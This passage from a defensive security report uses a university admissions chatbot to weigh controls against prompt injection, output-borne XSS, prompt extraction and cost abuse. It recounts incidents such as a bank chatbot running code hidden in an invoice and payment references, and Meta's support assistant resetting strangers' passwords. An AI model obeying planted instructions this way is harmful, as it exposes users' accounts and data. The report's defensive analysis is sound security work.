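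Lena's visitors could bring a staff member into the conversation by asking for one. Visitors to the admissions assistant can't do that, but the administrator who reads a weekly sample provides another opportunity. If she opens 2% of messages at random and an attacker sends 100 copies of the same one, the chance that she opens at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 87\%.$$

Opening it does harm only if the transcript viewer runs the message as code.

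### A bank's chatbot with the same flaw

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a similar flaw in an application where far more was at stake. A researcher tried his company's bank's new chatbot, which could look up transactions and add payees. The bank's page displayed parts of the model's answers as active web content. A filter blocked the best-known form of malicious code, but he had a less common form running within two minutes of first using the chatbot.

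So far he had attacked only his own session. To reach someone else's, he hid white text on the white background of a PDF invoice. If a customer uploaded the invoice and asked the chatbot to add the payee, the code ran in that customer's banking session. He warned that only extra authentication would then stop an attacker from emptying the account.

He also tried bank transfers, which require the victim only to ask the chatbot an ordinary question about recent transactions. Banks restrict the characters in a payment reference, which normally keeps web code out. He described the forbidden characters in words, split the text between two payments of one cent each, and relied on the model to restore the code, which conventional software would not have done. He also repeated some of the instructions in his question to the chatbot, which makes the demonstration slightly weaker.

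The bank first classified the flaw as affecting only the user who triggered it. Google's rules exclude misleading content in a researcher's own session for a similar reason. But the bank had overlooked that a stranger could reach that session through the invoice and the payment reference. After the researchers explained this, the bank accepted that other customers were at risk. It fixed the flaw two days after the report and less than three hours after acknowledging it. The researchers report no theft.

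### McHire's test account

McDonald's franchisees in the United States recruit through McHire, a system supplied by Paradox.ai, in which a chatbot called Olivia collects applicants' contact details and the shifts they can work. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry tried to manipulate Olivia and failed, as the chatbot seemed limited to preset replies. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, their account on ian.sh, explains how they got into the system anyway.

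They found a sign-in link for Paradox.ai staff and tried "123456" as both username and password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant. Everyone listed there worked for Paradox.ai, so they had not yet reached any real applicant's data.

They then applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how the site fetched their application. The browser requested each applicant's record by number, and theirs was about 64 million. When they requested a lower number, the server returned a stranger's name, contact details and chat, along with a token that allowed them to sign in as that applicant. The server had checked that they were signed in, but not that they were allowed to see that record. The shop whose server accepts any order number has the same flaw, although no language model was involved here.

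Either flaw alone would have done less damage, because the weak password by itself would have opened only the test restaurant, and an outsider would have needed another account to exploit the lack of a proper check on each record. Both flaws were in the administration system, so testing the chatbot for prompt injection would have missed them and given false reassurance.

The figure of 64 million refers to what the researchers could have read. It seems to come from the applicant numbers, so a person who applied twice may count twice. According to Krebs on Security (2025), Paradox.ai said that the researchers viewed and downloaded only five chats containing candidate information, and that it found no access by anyone else in its records. It also said that the test account had not been used since 2019 and should have been shut down. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's called the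 effect limited because the researchers had viewed only five records, but the privacy of all the applicants had depended on nobody else guessing the password.

The researchers reported the flaws at 5:46 pm on 30 June, and the password stopped working by 7:31 pm. Paradox.ai confirmed the following evening that it had resolved both issues. But Krebs on Security found that malware had separately stolen passwords from one of the company's developers in Vietnam that month, including some for accounts that the company held for other large employers. Paradox.ai replied that few of the stolen passwords were still valid. The company had passed two well-known security audits in 2019, and its annual penetration tests had missed the test account.

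A fraudster with a list of millions of people looking for low-paid work could send them fake job offers. The department has only 2,000 monthly users, so its log would be much less valuable to a fraudster, but a forgotten test account could expose all of it in the same way.

### Password resets at Meta

Meta's support assistant for Instagram, which could start a password reset, caused the largest documented harm among these cases. An attacker asked the assistant to use a new email address for someone else's account, and the system sent the means to reset the password to that address. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) attributes this to a bug in separate code, which failed to check the new address against the one already on the account.

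Pro-Iranian hackers circulated a video of the method on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. They also claimed to have taken short account names, which they valued at more than half a million dollars. The method did not work on accounts with two-factor authentication.

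Meta maintains that the support tool itself worked as intended. That may be accurate, but the system as a whole let a stranger into the account. Willison (2026) remarked that the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. The assistant was meant to help people reset passwords, so the attacker did not need to override its instructions, and a model that resisted every jailbreak could still have forwarded the request.

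The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. This national total is probably an upper bound, as Meta said of its Nebraska count, because the accounts' real owners may have requested some of the resets. According to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), attackers may have seen private messages and reached connected Facebook or Threads accounts. The exposure lasted 44 days, from 17 April to 31 May 2026. Meta turned the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks.

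The chatbot was as easy to reach as the car dealer's, and attacking it took no more skill. It could cause far greater harm because of the actions it could trigger. The department would create a similar risk if it let the admissions assistant change the email address on an application.

### Which failures reach the public

How each case became known affects what one can conclude from it.

| Case | Who brought it to light | Documented loss |
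|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet dealer | The people who manipulated the chatbot | No money or data; the chatbot went offline |
| DPD | The customer who manipulated it | No money or data; the AI element went offline |
| Air Canada | A customer with a screenshot | C$812.02 |
| MyCity | Journalists who tested it | No identified victims; about $500,000 of public money, by the mayor's figure |
| Cursor | A customer who posted about the reply | Cancelled subscriptions, number unknown |
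| Lenovo | Security researchers | None confirmed |
| Business bank | Security researchers | None reported |
| McHire | Security researchers | Five chats downloaded by the researchers |
| Meta | Hackers' posts, then official notices | Up to 20,225 accounts |

People who trick a chatbot for fun publish the result because that is their aim, but people who receive a convincing wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong. Moffatt's case became public because the error cost Moffatt money, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot and persisted for more than a year over less than C$900. The decision does not include a count of other travellers who received the same answer.

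Counting published cases can't show whether successful pranks or harmful wrong answers are more common, because nobody knows what share of each reaches the news. If one successful prank in ten were reported, but only one harmful wrong answer in 10,000, equal numbers of news stories would mean a thousand times as many harmful wrong answers as pranks. Published cases can't give a success rate either, because reports almost never include failed attempts. Horwitz is unusual in describing hours of failed attempts, but even he gave no total.

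Data breach notification laws create another imbalance in the evidence. They are why the record of Meta's case includes the number of victims, a start date and a named lawyer. An operator whose chatbot misstates a deadline doesn't have to file such a notice, so harm from wrong answers leaves much weaker evidence.

Researchers' disclosures show what an attacker could have done, but seldom whether anyone did it. Readers depend on the operator's records to learn that. Paradox.ai's assurance is somewhat credible if the company logged every request for an applicant's record, and much less so if it logged only sign-ins. Lenovo's statement that customers were not at risk also depends on what the company logged, and neither company's customers can check independently.

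Most of the listed incidents also involve well-known organisations. A national newspaper would probably not report that a university department's chatbot gave a false deadline, and a researcher who wants attention has little reason to test that chatbot. The lack of published incidents at small organisations is therefore poor evidence that their chatbots are safe. A department can learn more from its own transcripts and from applicants' complaints, provided that staff record a complaint about a wrong answer as an incident even when there was no attack.

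## Choosing controls to fit the threat model

A department with one part-time developer can't adopt every control that vendors and researchers recommend, so it needs to prioritize. It should first limit the damage that could occur even if the model follows an attacker's instructions completely. Then it can reduce the remaining nuisances, such as wrong answers, embarrassing text and wasted money. Finally, it needs a way to notice changes, because a new feature can undo the earlier work.

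Adding filters before restricting an assistant's data access wastes effort. If the assistant can read student records, an off-topic filter makes leaks rarer but doesn't make the worst possible leak any less severe. Removing that access prevents the assistant from exposing the records even when the filter fails.

### Why ordinary software has to enforce the bound

A control can pass the full-obedience test only if it holds no matter what the model writes. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call such controls deterministic when ordinary software enforces them, and they call prompt wording and detectors probabilistic. They prefer deterministic controls wherever a developer can express the requirement outside the model. A developer can do this for "search only the handbook" but not for "give correct answers".

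Software rules also fail, as happened at McHire, where an access check was missing. But a programmer can find that kind of fault, fix it and test the fix. David C warns that blocking known attack phrases provides no such fix, because attackers can reword an attack in infinitely many ways. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare the two approaches numerically for their healthcare assistant. They score how easy an attack path is as the lower of two values, one for gaining control of the prompt and one for the injection itself. Both values start at 3.89, the maximum on the scale. Guardrails on the injection alone reduce the path's score to 2.22, while hardening every route to the prompt reduces it to 1.62. Adding guardrails and human approval of important actions to the hardening doesn't reduce the score further.

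The operator of a public chatbot can't restrict access to the prompt, because anyone may type into it. The operator can add guardrails or reduce an attack's impact, which Nagaraja and Bahsi hold constant in their comparison. Under the standard formula, the injection attack they assess has a severity of 7.5 out of 10 without defences and 5.9 with guardrails. Lowering the impact on integrity from high to low, without any guardrails, would give 5.3. These scores are expert judgements, not measurements. Still, limiting what an attack can do lowers the score at least as much as making the attack harder, and the limit still applies when someone gets past the guardrails.

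### Seven controls that make the bound true

The server should control what each request can read or do. For the admissions assistant, it should accept only a short search phrase from the model, while the server's code fixes which documents to search and how many passages to return. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes a stricter version, the action-selector pattern, in which the model only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending customers a link to their last order, and never receives the results. An assistant built this way could direct applicants to handbook pages, and text planted in the handbook couldn't influence it. But it couldn't explain the rules on those pages, so a restricted search is probably the better compromise.

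The assistant also needs its own credentials. Its account should be able to read only the handbook, and no other application should share its key for the model provider, so that the department can cancel a stolen key without stopping other services. The department should also require strong passwords and two-factor authentication for the assistant's administrators, and delete old test accounts.

Keeping the conversation history on the server prevents visitors from forging earlier messages. Such forgeries made attacks far more successful in the tests by Kaya and colleagues. The browser then holds only a long random identifier for the session. The server should delete the history soon after the conversation ends. Nagaraja and Bahsi list uncleared sessions and unvalidated stored context among the weaknesses that let attackers interfere with later requests.

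Everything the model writes is untrusted text, as Lenovo's chatbot showed. The software must encode it before displaying it, both on the public page and in the transcript viewer, so that browsers show any code as text. Images need a separate rule because, if the page turns the model's formatting into images, the browser fetches each one from an address the model supplied, and that address can contain parts of the conversation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an attacker who persuades a customer to paste in a malicious prompt and collects the customer's data this way. The department can avoid this by disabling images and letting the server create all links from its own list of handbook pages. The model then supplies only a page number, so it can't invent a web address or repeat one an attacker planted.

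Text that outsiders can edit should stay out of the shared documents. A handbook that only staff edit meets this requirement, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an organisation can usually trace a malicious change in internal documents to the employee who made it. For shops that need customer reviews, they suggest a map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model call reads each review and returns only values for fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use". Ordinary software then combines the values. A malicious review can still misrepresent its own product, as any fake review can, but it can't change how the model reads the other reviews.

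Short retention limits what a thief can take. If one user in fifty types something sensitive, a 30-day log holds about 40 such conversations and a 14-day log about 19. With a 14-day log, an administrator who misses one weekly review can still read that week's transcripts at the next. But an applicant who receives a false deadline in June may not discover the mistake until July, after the transcript has been deleted. A button that lets applicants save their conversation would help, as would a rule that staff keep any transcript that someone complains about. The department can also keep records that contain no message text, such as which handbook page the server retrieved, for longer.

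The system prompt should contain no secrets, since users may recover it. Cisco describes system prompts as valuable intellectual property and recommends an AI firewall or filter to protect them. This protection may suit a company whose prompt contains proprietary methods, but the department can write instructions it would be willing to publish.

### Fewer wrong answers and clearer warnings

These seven controls do almost nothing to improve the assistant's accuracy. If it gives 200 wrong answers a month now, it will give about as many after the department installs all seven.

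Restricting the assistant to admissions helps a little, because the department can check a narrow subject more thoroughly. Cisco recommends telling the chatbot what to do over listing prohibitions, but gives no test results. The hardened prompt that worked for Kaya and colleagues used an explicit prohibition, so the department should include one. A separate off-topic check can enforce the same restriction, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that it makes one decision about the whole message. Someone who asks about the deadline and requests a history essay together may therefore get both.

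A link under each answer lets applicants check it, but many won't. For dates, fees and entry requirements, the page could quote the handbook word for word. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose this for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model finds the relevant parts of a leaflet, and users see only those parts. All the text is genuine, but the model may still leave out an important warning. Likewise, an applicant might see the general deadline but not the earlier one for overseas students. Exact quotations also read less naturally than an explanation, so the department might use them only where a small error could lead to someone losing a place.

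The assistant should also refuse to answer when the handbook contains no answer. Cisco warns that a model given no relevant passage may fall back on its training data, and suggests instructing it to say that it lacks the information. The server can enforce part of this rule by sending a fixed reply, without calling the model, when the search finds nothing relevant. A stricter relevance threshold prevents more errors but also rejects more questions that the assistant would have answered correctly. If it rejects another 300 questions a month, 100 of which would have received wrong answers, applicants lose two correct answers for each error avoided. That loss is worth accepting for questions about deadlines, but not for questions about directions to the open day.

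Honest labelling takes even less work. The page has to tell people that they are using AI. It should also say that answers can be wrong, name the page that contains the official rules, and give a way to reach a person. Giving the assistant a human name, like Cursor's "Sam", undermines the label. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* asks developers about the warning that answers can be wrong, and about how they will put things right after the model misinforms someone. For the department, this could mean correcting the handbook passage, contacting the applicant if possible, and deciding who can grant an extension.

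### What one script could cost

Suppose someone connects a coding program to the assistant and sends 20 requests a minute, each using 10,000 tokens. At an illustrative price of $2 per million tokens, the daily cost is

$$20 \times 60 \times 24 \times 10{,}000 = 288 \text{ million tokens}, \qquad 288 \times \$2 = \$576.$$

Applicants ask the assistant about 200 questions a day. If the system prompt, handbook passages, question and answer total 3,000 tokens, applicants use 0.6 million tokens a day, which costs $1.20. The script costs 480 times as much.

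| Limits in place | Tokens an attacker can use in a day | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 million | $576 |
| 50 questions per account, one account | 0.5 million | $1 |
| 50 questions per account, 100 accounts | 50 million | $100 |
| The same, with at most 3,000 tokens per question | 15 million | $30 |
| Total cap of $10 a day | 5 million | $10 |

Allowing each account 50 questions a day limits its cost to $1 a day and should affect almost no honest users, since the average applicant asks three questions a month. But a script can open many accounts with free email addresses, and 576 accounts would bring the bill back to its original level. Limiting the total cost therefore requires a cap across all accounts.

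With a $10 cap and ordinary traffic, however, nine accounts sending 10,000-token requests would reach the cap and shut applicants out. If the server limits the length of questions, replies and conversation history so that no request exceeds 3,000 tokens, the attacker needs about 30 accounts. The department could also split the cap into hourly allowances. An allowance of fifty cents pays for about 83 ordinary questions, and a script that exhausts it can't use the next hour's in advance.

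If the assistant has no sign-up, the server has to count requests by internet address, which is less fair. Twenty pupils who each ask three questions during a careers lesson may share one school address, so a limit of 50 would block their last ten questions. The department could allow more questions per address and rely more on the total cap.

Cisco recommends that chatbots scale automatically to handle floods of messages. Scaling keeps the service available, but if the operator pays per token, it also lets an attacker run up a larger bill, so the operator has to set a spending cap first. The department should test whether its provider's spending limit stops requests or only sends a warning. If a script starts sending requests at 6 pm on Friday and nobody reads the warning until 9 am on Monday, the bill will be about $1,500.

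### Matching controls to attacks

The table matches these controls to the attacks on the assistant. The last column shows the burden each control places on applicants, because a control can annoy legitimate applicants even if it deters few attackers.

| Attack or failure | Control | Remaining risk | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic or rude text | Narrow system prompt, off-topic check | Some gets through and may appear in a screenshot | Some relevant questions refused |
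| Extraction of the system prompt | No secrets in it | The wording becomes public | None |
| Forged conversation history | History kept on the server | Ordinary injection still works sometimes | None |
| Access to other records | Server-side checks, separate read-only credentials | A bug in the check | None |
| Code in an answer or transcript | Encoding before display, no images | A page that a developer forgot to protect | Plainer formatting |
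| Planted text in shared documents | Only staff-edited pages | A stolen or misused editor's account | No reviews or forum advice in answers |
| Theft of the log | Short retention, few readers | Recent questions become public | Less evidence in a later dispute |
| Free computing | Limits on size, users and total spending | The service pauses when the cap is reached | Heavy users and shared addresses may have to wait |
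| False or misleading answers | Quoted rules, links, refusal without evidence | A missed exception, or a reader who doesn't check | More unanswered questions |

Most of the controls that enforce the bound burden applicants little or not at all. The burden is greater when the department tries to judge the meaning of a question or an answer, because it is sometimes wrong, which is another reason to start with the bound.

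### Logs and an off switch

The department needs to know when its assumptions stop being true. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend that logs include the identity of each retrieved document, the arguments of each tool call, the model's version and any detector's decisions, as well as the questions and answers. With these details, staff can trace a false deadline to an outdated handbook page or a change of model. University of Illinois reviewers also ask who reads the logs and when, which small teams can easily leave undecided.

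Failed tool calls are especially useful to monitor. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so rejected calls can reveal it early. The admissions assistant has only one search function and should almost never produce a rejected call, so a dozen in an hour would justify an automatic alert. This alert doesn't require a model to judge anyone's intentions.

Nagaraja and Bahsi leave logging out of their exploitability scores because it doesn't make an attack harder. Logging is useful for cutting attacks short and finding errors. Checking 60 answers a week at two minutes each takes the administrator two hours. If one answer in thirty is wrong, she'll find about two errors. That is too few to measure accuracy precisely, but each may reveal a confusing passage that has misled many other applicants.

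A fixed test list is a quicker check. The department could write ten attacks and 50 questions with known answers, then run them whenever someone changes the model, the system prompt, the search or the handbook.

An off switch should replace the model with an ordinary handbook search. At least two people need permission to use the switch, and they should agree in advance on what would make them use it. Without that agreement, the department may react faster to a viral joke than to a false deadline. Turning the assistant off also gives staff time to find the right repair. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang note that the repair could involve the prompt, a retrieval filter, a data source or a return to an earlier version of the model.

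### Design first, or layers of detection?

David C's December 2025 advice for the National Cyber Security Centre focuses on safeguards that limit what a system can do, because nobody can reliably keep malicious text away from the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly propose, as a design principle, that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger a consequential action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models, so they recommend agents that can do only particular tasks. Meta's Agents Rule of Two applies similar reasoning to combinations of capabilities.

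Where an attack could cause serious harm, the stronger argument is for making the harmful action impossible rather than relying on a detector. A detector that misses only one attack in a thousand could still miss the one that empties an account. If the system's design makes that transfer impossible, the account is safe even when the detector fails to recognise the attack.

System design helps less when the harm is in the text the model writes. In the plan-then-execute pattern, for example, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted content. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to a manager, text planted in the calendar can't add a second recipient. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that the planted text can change what the email says. A public assistant mainly produces text, so most of its remaining problems are of this kind. In their example of a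 furniture shop's chatbot, they conclude that the main difficulty is keeping the chatbot on the subject of furniture. The first design they consider is a topic classifier, which is itself a kind of detector.

Cisco recommends filtering questions and answers, scanning documents, keeping conversations on topic and limiting traffic. It sells security products, so it has an interest in recommending many layers, but others also support layering. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider no single defence sufficient, and Meta describes its rule as a supplement to other precautions. An extra layer can help when an earlier one contains an unknown bug. For example, an output filter that removed web code might have protected Lenovo's support staff while the transcript viewer was still vulnerable. Layers also stop many casual attackers, who don't adapt their attacks.

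Both sides therefore accept some of the other's controls but differ over which to rely on. For a public chatbot, the choice depends on how the harm from a missed attack compares with the harm from a false alarm. If one question in 1,000 were an attack, the best detector that Shire and Kim tested would block 74 honest questions to stop six attacks, so blocking would be worthwhile only if the average attack did at least about 12 times as much harm as refusing an honest applicant. If the department received attacks at GOV.UK Chat's rate, the detector would stop about 115 attacks and block 73 honest questions. Even then, blocking might not be worthwhile, because most of those attacks would harm nobody, while some of the applicants refused would give up or miss something important.

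The department should therefore rely on the application's design to limit the harm an attack can do, and use an injection detector, if it has one, to choose which transcripts staff read. The case for blocking inputs the detector flags is stronger for GOV.UK Chat, because an offensive answer with the government's name on it would attract much more attention. The case is stronger still for an agent that can make payments, but only if blocking is used in addition to limits on the payments.

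### Costly controls that this class can omit

An operator whose application really has bounded impact can skip several expensive measures. The department doesn't need an injection detector that blocks questions, or a firewall to keep its system prompt secret. It also doesn't need to verify applicants' identities, since the assistant gives everyone the same public information.

More elaborate agent designs would also add little. In the dual LLM pattern, one model plans the work and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while another reads that text and has no tools. This protects powerful tools from planted instructions, but the assistant's only tool searches a public handbook. In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program that calls the tools and other models, which is excessive for an application that runs the same search each time.

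Human approval of each action is another control to omit, because the assistant takes no action that needs approval. Nagaraja and Bahsi place it at the highest of their four cost levels because it requires staff for as long as the service runs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, so approval can give false reassurance.

The department can also skip fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the operator's own examples. Cisco warns that fine-tuning can weaken the supplier's built-in safeguards. If it uses an unmodified commercial model, the department can skip some of the University of Illinois review questions, such as those about cleaning training data and adding a watermark.

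Some inexpensive measures are necessary however little the assistant can do. The department still has to install security updates on the server, encode text in the transcript viewer, and state on the page that the page uses AI. It should spend some of the time it saves on checking answers, which is the most direct way to reduce the harm that applicants are most likely to suffer.

### Changes that require a new assessment

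Meta's three properties are a convenient way to spot a change that matters. The admissions assistant has only one of them, because it processes untrustworthy input but can't reach private data, change anything or communicate externally. The rule permits two without supervision, but it aims to prevent only the most serious consequences of prompt injection, so operators of this class of application should reassess as soon as they add a second.

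A button that emails an answer to any address would give the assistant a second property, external communication. This still satisfies the rule, but Meta lists spam among the threats that the rule doesn't cover. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but doesn't by itself establish which actions someone has authorised. Before adding any tool that writes data or sends messages, the department has to decide who can request the action, which values the server will accept and whether staff can reverse the result. For the email button, the server could send only to an address that the applicant has already confirmed.

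If the assistant can access account data, such as the status of an application, applicants must sign in and the assistant's permissions must not exceed theirs. The safest arrangement is probably a separate assistant inside the applicant portal, which starts a new conversation and receives nothing from the public one. If this assistant can also change an application, it has all three properties, and Meta would require human approval or another reliable check. David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

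Memory between conversations would undermine two of the existing controls. The assistant would keep personal details beyond the 14-day limit, and a false or malicious statement from one session could affect later ones. The department would need to test that each applicant's memories stay separate, set an expiry date for them, and let applicants see and delete their own.

A wider audience can change the assessment even if the software stays the same. If the university adopted the assistant for 40,000 users who behaved like the original 2,000, the assistant would answer 120,000 questions a month, about 4,000 of them wrongly, and about 800 users might type something sensitive. The administrator's 60 answers a week would cover only 0.2% of the total. An exploit that costs $1,000 to develop would cost 2.5 cents per potential victim instead of 50. The assessment also depends on who the new users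 are. School pupils may reveal more about themselves, and overseas applicants may depend on rules that the handbook explains badly.

The department should also reassess if it adds documents that outsiders can edit, because that gives strangers a way to reach other users. Updating the model or rewording the system prompt doesn't change what an attacker could reach, so the department can normally just rerun its test list and compare the results with those from the previous version.
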